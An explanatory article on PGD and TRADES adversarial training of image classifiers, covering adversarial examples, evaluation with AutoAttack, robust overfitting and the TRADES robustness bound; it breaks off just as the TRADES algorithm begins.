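# PGD and TRADES adversarial training of image classifiers and their effects on latent representations, decision boundaries and accuracy

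## What are adversarial examples, latent representations and data manifolds?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to resist inputs altered to fool it. Researchers have studied it most on image classifiers, programs that give a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier that does well on ordinary photographs will often fail on copies whose pixel values an attacker has shifted by amounts a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training makes such copies while the network is still learning and teaches it to label them correctly. The two standard forms are PGD training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and TRADES, which followed in 2019. Both greatly raise accuracy under attack but usually lower accuracy on unaltered images.

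### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list to the next layer. An image's latent representation is the list that a hidden layer produces for it. In most work on adversarial training, the term refers to the output of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. In the wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained, the final block has 640 filters, so the latent representation of each image at that layer has 640 numbers.

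The last layer turns the latent representation h into one score per class by a linear formula, z = Wh + b, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. For training, the network also converts the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so the loss is small when p is high. Standard training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over unaltered images and doesn't account for images an attacker might make from them.

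Because the last step is linear, it can tell two classes apart only where a hyperplane, a flat surface, separates their latent representations. The earlier layers have to produce representations that can be separated this way, which is why much of the debate about adversarial training concerns the penultimate layer.

### Adversarial examples and the ε-ball

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. For an image x that the classifier correctly labels as class c, an adversarial example is another valid image z, within distance ε of x, that the classifier assigns to a different class. All the images within that distance form the ε-ball around x. The most common measure of distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this limit, an attacker may change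 every pixel value in the image by up to ε.

Four image datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with only 600 images per class. ImageNet has about a million larger colour photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks are usually given these at 224 by 224 pixels.

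On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is ε = 8/255. On a scale of 0 to 255, this lets a colour value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the range in either direction. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which set up the field's main leaderboard, uses the same limit for CIFAR-100 and half of it, 4/255, for ImageNet. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, so limits above that don't make sense.

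These limits are meant to keep the true label the same everywhere in the ε-ball. At 8/255 this holds for most CIFAR-10 images but apparently not for all. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images made by attacking a very robust network. From this small study they estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of such images. If they are right, a classifier could get a perfect score on the usual CIFAR-10 robustness test only by agreeing with some labels that people would reject.

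### Decision boundary and margin

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, and an image's margin is its distance from the nearest point of that boundary. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier predicts "dark" when x₁ + x₂ is below 1 and "light" otherwise. The decision boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The image (0.3, 0.5), whose true label is "dark", falls on the dark side.

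In the ℓ∞ norm, the ε-ball around this image is a square. With ε = 0.08, the corner nearest the line is (0.38, 0.58), whose coordinates add up to 0.96, so the classifier labels every image in the square correctly. With ε = 0.12, that corner moves to (0.42, 0.62), whose coordinates add up to 1.04, and it becomes an adversarial example. The square first touches the line at ε = 0.1, which is the margin.

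For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the ℓ∞ margin is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, Σ|wᵢ|. This sum has one term per input value, or 3,072 terms for a CIFAR-10 image. Thousands of tiny changes, each pushing the score toward the decision boundary, can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

A deep network's decision boundary bends in complicated ways through pixel space, although the boundary between any two classes is flat in the penultimate layer. A wide gap between classes in the latent space does not guarantee a wide margin in pixel space, because the layers in between may turn a small change to the image into a large change to its representation.

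### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, and measuring it takes one pass through the test set. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues strictly define it, is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change, that is, the share with the right label and a margin larger than ε. Computing this exactly is generally intractable, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still labelled correctly. Each successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining images, so the reported number is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Other methods certify a lower bound, but this is often far below the true value.

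A network's accuracy under attack depends on the attack. One network from Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 56.1% of images altered by a single-step attack. The PGD attack takes repeated small steps that raise the loss, returning to the ε-ball after each one. With the same network and ε, accuracy was 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty.

Testing with a weak attack can rank two methods in the wrong order. *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2023) lists CIFAR-10 results for ordinary PGD training and for GAIRAT, a variant that weights some training images more than others. GAIRAT is more accurate against 20 steps of PGD, at 59.54% to 55.08%, but much less accurate against the stronger AutoAttack, at 40.30% to 51.69%.

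Croce and Hein built the AutoAttack test to deal with this problem. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss (the direction in which to change the pixels) rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predicted label, so a network can appear robust just because its scores are large.

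Their remedy combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the class scores, with no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published deterministic models this way and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. One CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

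RobustBench ranks classifiers by this test. As the CIFAR-10 leaderboard stood in April 2026, it included these entries:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (original version, ε = 0.031) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Top entry (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

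The rows are not a controlled comparison, because the networks differ in size and the top-ranked entry also trained on 300 million synthetic images. Still, the first row shows that a good classifier trained without adversarial training has no robust accuracy under this test.

AutoAttack remains RobustBench's standard tool (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026), but Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test, and it can greatly overestimate robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a defence that adds random noise to the image and pools the predictions of several layers. The defence scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack because the noise and the pooling rule had made the gradients nearly useless, a problem known as gradient masking. When the researchers averaged over the noise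 and attacked a version without the pooling rule, accuracy fell to about 11% on a sample of 100 images. The first version of their study also contained an error, a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

RobustBench excludes randomised defences for this reason. The problem is less of a concern for the deterministic networks that PGD training and TRADES produce. Bartoldson and colleagues report that a careful 40-step PGD attack gives a robust accuracy only about one percentage point above AutoAttack's.

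### Two meanings of "manifold"

In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent. It may sit inside a much larger space, as the surface of a globe sits in a room. Papers on adversarial training use the word for two different things, often without specifying which.

Nearly every possible combination of pixel values looks like noise, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) observes, and the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image. Many researchers infer from such facts that real images lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface in pixel space with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels.

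*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the dimension of the data manifold for several image datasets. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a radius r of a point grows roughly as r to the power d, so d can be estimated from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. The estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, although each ImageNet image has 150,528 pixel values.

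These figures make the manifold hypothesis plausible but don't prove it. Pope and colleagues call it controversial and acknowledge that nobody can be sure a given dataset resembles a sample from a manifold. Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend heavily on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to the same 6,742 images of the digit 1. Seven of the estimates were between about 8 and 15, and the eighth was 85.

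Images may also lie on several separate surfaces rather than one. One can imagine gradually bending any handwritten 2 into any other 2, but bending a 2 into an 8 would produce shapes in between that are neither. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea. A single image generator of the usual kind can produce only a connected set of images, so if the real images fall into separate pieces, one generator per class should do better than one for all classes, given the same amount of computation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the per-class generators did better, while generators assigned to random groups of images did not. On CIFAR-100 the per-class generators did worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class. The data manifold is therefore an assumption about images that has decent evidence behind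 it, but its shape is unknown.

A class manifold belongs to the latent space of a particular network. For example, a network's dog manifold is the cloud of points formed by its latent representations of many dog images. The word "manifold" is used loosely here, since nobody checks that the cloud is smooth. But the cloud's existence doesn't have to be assumed, because anyone with the network and the images can measure it.

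Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) measured the geometry of class manifolds in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the manifolds' effective dimension fell from more than 80 near the input to about 20 just before the class scores, and their radius, relative to the distance between their centres, fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Smaller and flatter manifolds are easier to separate with hyperplanes. In the same network with random weights, the geometry hardly improved from layer to layer, so the improvement comes from training.

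Adversarial training changes a classifier's latent representations, and researchers disagree on how far this harms the classifier. Mi and colleagues hold that it destroys the neighbourhood relations among clean images in the penultimate layer, and that this is closely tied to the loss of clean accuracy. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) report a benefit in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. They followed the ε-ball around single images through the layers of ImageNet networks. The standard network spread the ball out, while the adversarially trained one kept its width roughly stable. Both findings could be true of the same network, because Mi and colleagues studied where clean images lie relative to one another, while Dapello and colleagues studied how far one image's representation moves when its pixels change. It remains unclear whether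 this stability requires the disorder among clean images or whether better training could remove that disorder.

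## How does PGD adversarial training work?

PGD training replaces each training image with the hardest version of it that an attacker could make, and teaches the network to label that version correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change to the pixels and L the cross-entropy loss. The inner maximisation, in brackets, holds the weights fixed and searches for the δ within the ε-ball that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation searches for weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. When ε = 0, the attacker can't change the image, so the problem reduces to standard training.

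Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They are useful here because a low enough worst-case loss guarantees that no attack within the limit can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. If the worst-case loss for an image is below log 2 (about 0.693), the network gives the correct class a probability above one half everywhere in the ε-ball. However, the guarantee depends on knowing the true maximum loss, and the PGD attack searches for that maximum but may not find it.

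### One training step

Training goes through the images in small batches. For each batch, PGD training does the following:

1. **Random start.** It adds to every pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. **Signed gradient step.** It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel value by a fixed amount α, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.
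3. **Projection.** It returns any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value. In the ℓ∞ norm, this just means clipping each value separately.
4. **Repetition.** It repeats the second and third operations a fixed number of times.
5. **Weight update.** It computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked image, this time with respect to the weights, and changes the weights to lower that loss.

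In symbols, each attack step is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL)), where Π is the projection. Using only the sign of the gradient makes α easy to choose, because every value moves by the same amount whatever the gradient's size. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack once per image in each pass through the data, since the image gets a new random start in the next pass. The main drawback is the extra computation, because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. A seven-step attack raises the number of these passes from one to eight per batch.

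A linear classifier of two-pixel images can illustrate the attack. Its score is w·x with w = (2, −1), and a positive score means class +1. The image x = (0.3, 0.2) has the label +1. The attacker uses ε = 0.15 and α = 0.06 and, for simplicity, starts at x itself. The loss for this label is log(1 + e^(−score)), the logistic loss, which is the two-class form of cross-entropy. The attacker raises this loss by lowering the first pixel, whose weight is positive, and raising the second, whose weight is negative.

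| Attack step | Image | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.30, 0.20) | 0.40 | 0.513 |
| 1 | (0.24, 0.26) | 0.22 | 0.589 |
| 2 | (0.18, 0.32) | 0.04 | 0.673 |
| 3 | (0.15, 0.35) | −0.05 | 0.718 |

The third step would move each pixel 0.18 from its original value, so the projection clips the change to 0.15. The score is now negative, so the classifier misclassifies the image. The attack can succeed because the image's margin, 0.4 / (2 + 1) or about 0.133, is slightly less than ε.

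A gradient step at the attacked image, with a learning rate of 1, then changes w to about (2.08, −0.82). The score at (0.15, 0.35) rises to 0.02, and the margin of the original image grows to 0.158, so no change within ε can fool the classifier. Standard training would take the step at the clean image instead, which gives w of about (2.12, −0.92) and a margin of 0.149, so an attack could still succeed. The two updates raise the clean score by similar amounts, but the update at the attacked image also shrinks the sum of the absolute weights, which determines how much an attacker can move the score.

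### Does the attack find the worst case?

In the linear example, the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so PGD finds the exact maximum, and a single step of 0.15 would also have found it. The loss of a deep network is nonlinear within the ε-ball and has many local maxima, so one would expect the inner problem to be intractable. Earlier researchers had settled for a linear approximation.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the ε-ball, but the final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The loss also levelled off after a few steps. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, and therefore that a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks.

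They acknowledged that the experiment couldn't rule out isolated maxima that gradients rarely lead to. Later tests suggest that the conjecture was roughly right for networks trained this way. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy is less than two percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 20 steps of PGD. AutoAttack is stronger partly because it searches more carefully. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, its adaptive version of PGD starts with a step of 2ε, adds momentum, and can halve the step at set checkpoints. When it halves the step, it restarts from the best point so far.

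### Why can the network learn from the attacked image?

The weight update treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. Suppose one change to the image, δ*, gives a strictly higher loss than any other. After a very small change in the weights, the worst attack will still be at or very near δ*, so the worst-case loss changes at the same rate as the loss at δ*. The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights is therefore the gradient of the loss at the attacked image, and a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss.

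The theorem requires the loss to be differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that varies continuously. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, do not meet this condition, but Mądry and colleagues argue that the points where it fails are so rare that training never reaches them. The theorem also requires the true maximum, whereas PGD finds a local one. They argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies instead on the good results in practice.

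A third difficulty is that when several attacks tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues proved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), refuting Mądry and colleagues' inference from the theorem that the gradient at any of the tied attacks could be used. Slides by Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a simple version of the counterexample. Suppose the network has one weight θ, δ ranges from −1 to 1, and the loss is θδ. The worst-case loss is then |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0, where every δ gives a loss of zero and so all of them tie. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update moves θ below zero. The attacker can then switch to δ = −1, so the worst-case loss rises, however small the step was. The original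 proof had shown that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but where that loss has a kink, moving the opposite way can raise it too.

Exact ties may be rare in real networks, but near-ties seem common. Cevher reports that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues also saw. To address this, Latorre and colleagues proposed computing several attacks per image and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, combining their gradients into the best joint direction. On CIFAR-10, this raised robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a common rescaling of activations), and Latorre and colleagues say they cannot explain why with current theory. Danskin's theorem therefore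 gives a reason to expect PGD training to work, but does not prove that it does. Stronger evidence comes from the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

Training may not reach a stable end point even if each step is good, because each update changes the attacks that come next. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating between the best attack and the best classifier may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model where a unique robust solution exists. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) give a small example of this instability in *MemLoss*. They trained a two-layer network on points in a plane and compared it late in training, at epochs 115 and 116 (an epoch is one pass through the training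 data). After epoch 116, the network handled that epoch's attacks but made more errors on the attacks from epoch 115.

### The original results

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε = 8/255 and used seven steps of size 2/255. They compared three kinds of training on two versions of a residual network, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. One of the three, single-step training, uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one signed gradient step of size ε.

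| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, single-step | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, single-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under attack from almost zero to 45.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. It worked far better on MNIST, where training used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. The MNIST network reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker could go slightly beyond the 0.3 limit used in training.

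The MNIST network was small enough for the researchers to inspect. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. The layer therefore only produced copies of the image with pixels below some threshold set to zero, which removes small changes to dark pixels. The researchers then tried building these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image, so these features alone are not enough to make a network robust.

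### Why does capacity matter?

The table also shows that widening the network raises clean accuracy more under PGD training (7.9 points) than under standard training (2.5 points). As a result, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and by 7.9 points in the wide one.

The effect was more extreme on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks classified digits well after standard training, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image. No attack can change such a classifier's answer, but it is right only about one time in ten. Larger networks did not have this problem, and the loss on attacked images fell as capacity grew. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated decision boundary that robust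 classification requires. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that robust accuracy still depends much more on a network's size and design than standard accuracy does.

### Why does single-step training fail?

In the table, the networks trained on single-step attacks classify attacked images better than clean ones, but they have no resistance to PGD. Mądry and colleagues argue that FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to recognise them. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear across the ball, so one step finds nearly the same image as PGD, but this no longer holds at ε = 8/255.

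The failure is also sudden, and researchers now call it catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch while the network continued to resist FGSM. Saving the weights more often showed that the fall took about 75 batches. During the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the direction of the training attack, previously close to that of a PGD attack, became unrelated to it. By then the network was effectively training on clean images.

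Pan's explanation is that the change barely affects the training loss, so the loss doesn't push the weights back. At intervals through the collapse, he moved in a straight line from a running average of recent weights to the current weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but once the collapse had happened, the model lost 69–77% of its robustness along the same path. The running average kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

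*SORA* (2026) groups several of the many ways to prevent the collapse, including adding random noise before the step and penalising gradients that change direction within the ε-ball. Pan resets the weights to their running average when validation robustness drops. This does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too, but it worked in all four CIFAR-10 runs of a method with extra loss terms. With so few runs, Pan calculates that the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%.

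With such safeguards, single-step training is now nearly as effective as PGD training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty methods on the same networks and data. On CIFAR-10, one single-step method, LIET, reached 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack after about 2,600 seconds of training, while PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% after about 7,000. Multi-step attacks are therefore not strictly necessary for robustness, but PGD training achieves it without special measures against collapse.

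### What is standard now?

Pan and Yao still call PGD training the "de facto standard", and its core has hardly changed since 2017. Most current studies on CIFAR-10 keep the perturbation limit of 8/255 and the step size of 2/255 but take ten steps instead of seven. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes these settings as common, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses them. Ten steps are enough to move a pixel value across the full 16/255 width of the ε-ball, while seven steps can move it at most 14/255.

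Papers that report results for "adversarial training" do not always use the same procedure. The number of PGD steps varies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses seven, *Ignition Phase* (2025) uses twenty, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment* uses only two on ImageNet to save computation. Some researchers also depart from the original method by mixing in clean images. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), attacked images normally make up half of each batch, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives equal weight to the clean and adversarial losses.

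The outer minimisation now has standard settings too: stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls late in training, and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which steadily shrinks the weights. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compared this weight decay with smaller values and found that networks with the same clean accuracy could still differ in robustness.

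### Robust overfitting

Running PGD training for longer can lower robust accuracy on test images, whereas longer standard training rarely hurts test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) discovered this effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and named it robust overfitting. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then declined to 48.6% by the end, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Robust accuracy also fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet.

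A network with robust overfitting resists PGD, but increasingly only on the training images. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only a weak attack and not PGD.

The simplest remedy for this overfitting is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the weights that did best. With a smaller network, these weights reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best weights from any point in training. Penalties on the size of the weights and two methods of altering the training images all did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. Only extra data clearly helped. With 500,000 additional images labelled by a standard classifier, the best weights reached 59.8%.

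This finding changed how researchers compare methods. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% accuracy under the attack used in the TRADES paper, slightly above the 56.6% reported there for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of almost all the newer algorithms. Researchers now routinely select weights on a validation set, and some studies, such as *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), report both the best and the final epoch to show the decline.

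The other common measure is to average the weights over the course of training. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%. Both versions used the weights that did best on a validation set, so averaging improved robustness beyond what early stopping provides.

Cevher suspects that the training objective itself causes robust overfitting. An attacker wants a wrong label, but the change that raises cross-entropy most is not always the one most likely to produce it. He and his colleagues instead run a separate attack toward each wrong class, raising its score relative to the correct one, and train on the most successful result. Their ten-step version showed no robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. It has not replaced the usual method, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*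 still counts robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training. Early stopping and weight averaging only partly reduce it.

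## How does TRADES differ from PGD training?

PGD training updates the network on attacked images only. Its loss does not distinguish images that the network misclassifies even without an attack from those it misclassifies only under attack. TRADES has a separate loss term for each kind of error, and the user chooses how to weight them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives TRADES from an upper bound on robust error. The name is short for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization".

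### Natural error and boundary error

The robust error of a classifier is the share of images whose ε-ball contains at least one image that the classifier mislabels. The ball includes the clean image itself, so there are two ways for this to happen. Either the classifier already mislabels the clean image, which counts as natural error, or it labels the clean image correctly but the decision boundary passes within ε, which counts as boundary error. No image can belong to both groups, so

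robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. For the four CIFAR-10 networks whose AutoAttack results appeared earlier, the split is:

| Network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.22% | 94.78% | 100% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% |
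| TRADES (original version) | 15.08% | 31.84% | 46.92% |
| Top entry (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 6.32% | 19.97% | 26.29% |

The TRADES network makes about two more natural errors and about eleven fewer boundary errors per hundred images than the PGD-trained network. The top entry on RobustBench, which was trained with extra images, makes fewer errors of both kinds than either network.

### The striped interval

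Zhang and colleagues used a small example to show that the two errors can conflict. Each "image" is a single number x, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.1, the interval is divided into ten stripes of width 0.1 whose true labels alternate, negative from 0 to 0.1, positive from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. The Bayes classifier, which always predicts the most probable label, follows the stripes and has a natural error of 0. But every point lies within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can always change the prediction. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the points, but no attack can change its prediction.

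| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The conflict arises because the stripes are no wider than ε, so the attacker can change the true label along with the prediction. If an attacker moves x from 0.15 to 0.22, the new point's true label is negative, but the Bayes classifier is counted as wrong for predicting negative. If the attacker could move x by only 0.01, the Bayes classifier's robust error would be 0.18 (nine boundaries, with 0.01 exposed on either side of each), and no other classifier could do better. The usual perturbation limits for image datasets are meant to keep the true label fixed. The example therefore proves that a trade-off is possible, but the one seen on CIFAR-10 needs further explanation.

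### A bound that gradient descent can lower

Gradient descent cannot minimise either error directly, because an image is either right or wrong and a tiny change in the weights usually changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues replaced each error with a smooth quantity that is at least as large. They worked with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a classifier that predicts the sign of a score f(x). A surrogate loss φ stands in for the count of errors. One example is the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(0, 1 − a), which is large when a is negative. Their Theorem 3.1 states that

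R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + average of [ max over x′ in the ε-ball of φ(f(x′)f(x)/λ) ]

The left side is the amount by which the robust error exceeds R*_nat, the lowest natural error any classifier could have. On the right, R_φ(f) is the average of φ(f(x)y) over clean images, and R*_φ is its lowest possible value. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess loss into excess error, and for the hinge loss it leaves the number unchanged. The last term measures how far an attacker can make an image's score disagree with its clean score. The constant λ can be any positive number.

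A classifier is close to the best possible if its clean loss is near the minimum and no attack within ε makes its prediction differ much from its clean prediction. The theorem requires φ to be non-negative, with φ(0) at least 1, and "classification-calibrated". This last condition means that wherever one label is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign must have a higher expected loss than the best score.

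The proof starts by subtracting R*_nat from the robust error, which leaves the excess natural error plus the boundary error. An older result on calibrated losses bounds the excess natural error by the ψ⁻¹ term. The boundary error is the probability that an image is classified correctly but lies within ε of the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues drop the requirement of a correct prediction, which can only raise this probability. The result is the probability that some x′ in the ε-ball gets a different prediction from x, which makes f(x′)f(x) negative. Since φ is at least 1 for negative values, its worst-case average is at least as large as this probability. Dropping the requirement also removes the label y from the last term.

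A companion theorem shows that the two sides come arbitrarily close for some data distributions and classifiers, so no better bound of this kind holds in every case. The bound may still be loose for real images. Zhang and colleagues checked this by training a network to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart, with ε = 0.1. They call the resulting gap of 0.006 to 0.007 between the two sides very small, but the robust error was itself only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the robust error.

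### The training objective

For practical use, Zhang and colleagues dropped ψ⁻¹, left λ to set the balance, and replaced φ with a loss for many classes. In its usual modern form, the TRADES objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ L(p(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ε-ball of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) ]

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives image x, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two lists of probabilities p and q is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they become more different.

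The notation for the weight β varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ, so a small λ favours robustness. Other papers write it as λ, including *Robust Local Features for Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Song, He and colleagues, 2019) and *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022). The "λ = 6" that Song and colleagues use is therefore "1/λ = 6" in Zhang and colleagues' notation.

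The original paper also describes the penalty as a cross-entropy between the two predictions, while implementations use KL divergence. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The clean prediction is fixed during the attack, so the same perturbation maximizes both versions. The versions differ in the weight update, when the clean prediction can change. For example, if both predictions are (0.9, 0.1), the KL divergence is zero, but the cross-entropy is 0.325 and can fall further if the network becomes more confident.

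### The algorithm, and why the attack needs an offset

For each batch, TRADES does the following:

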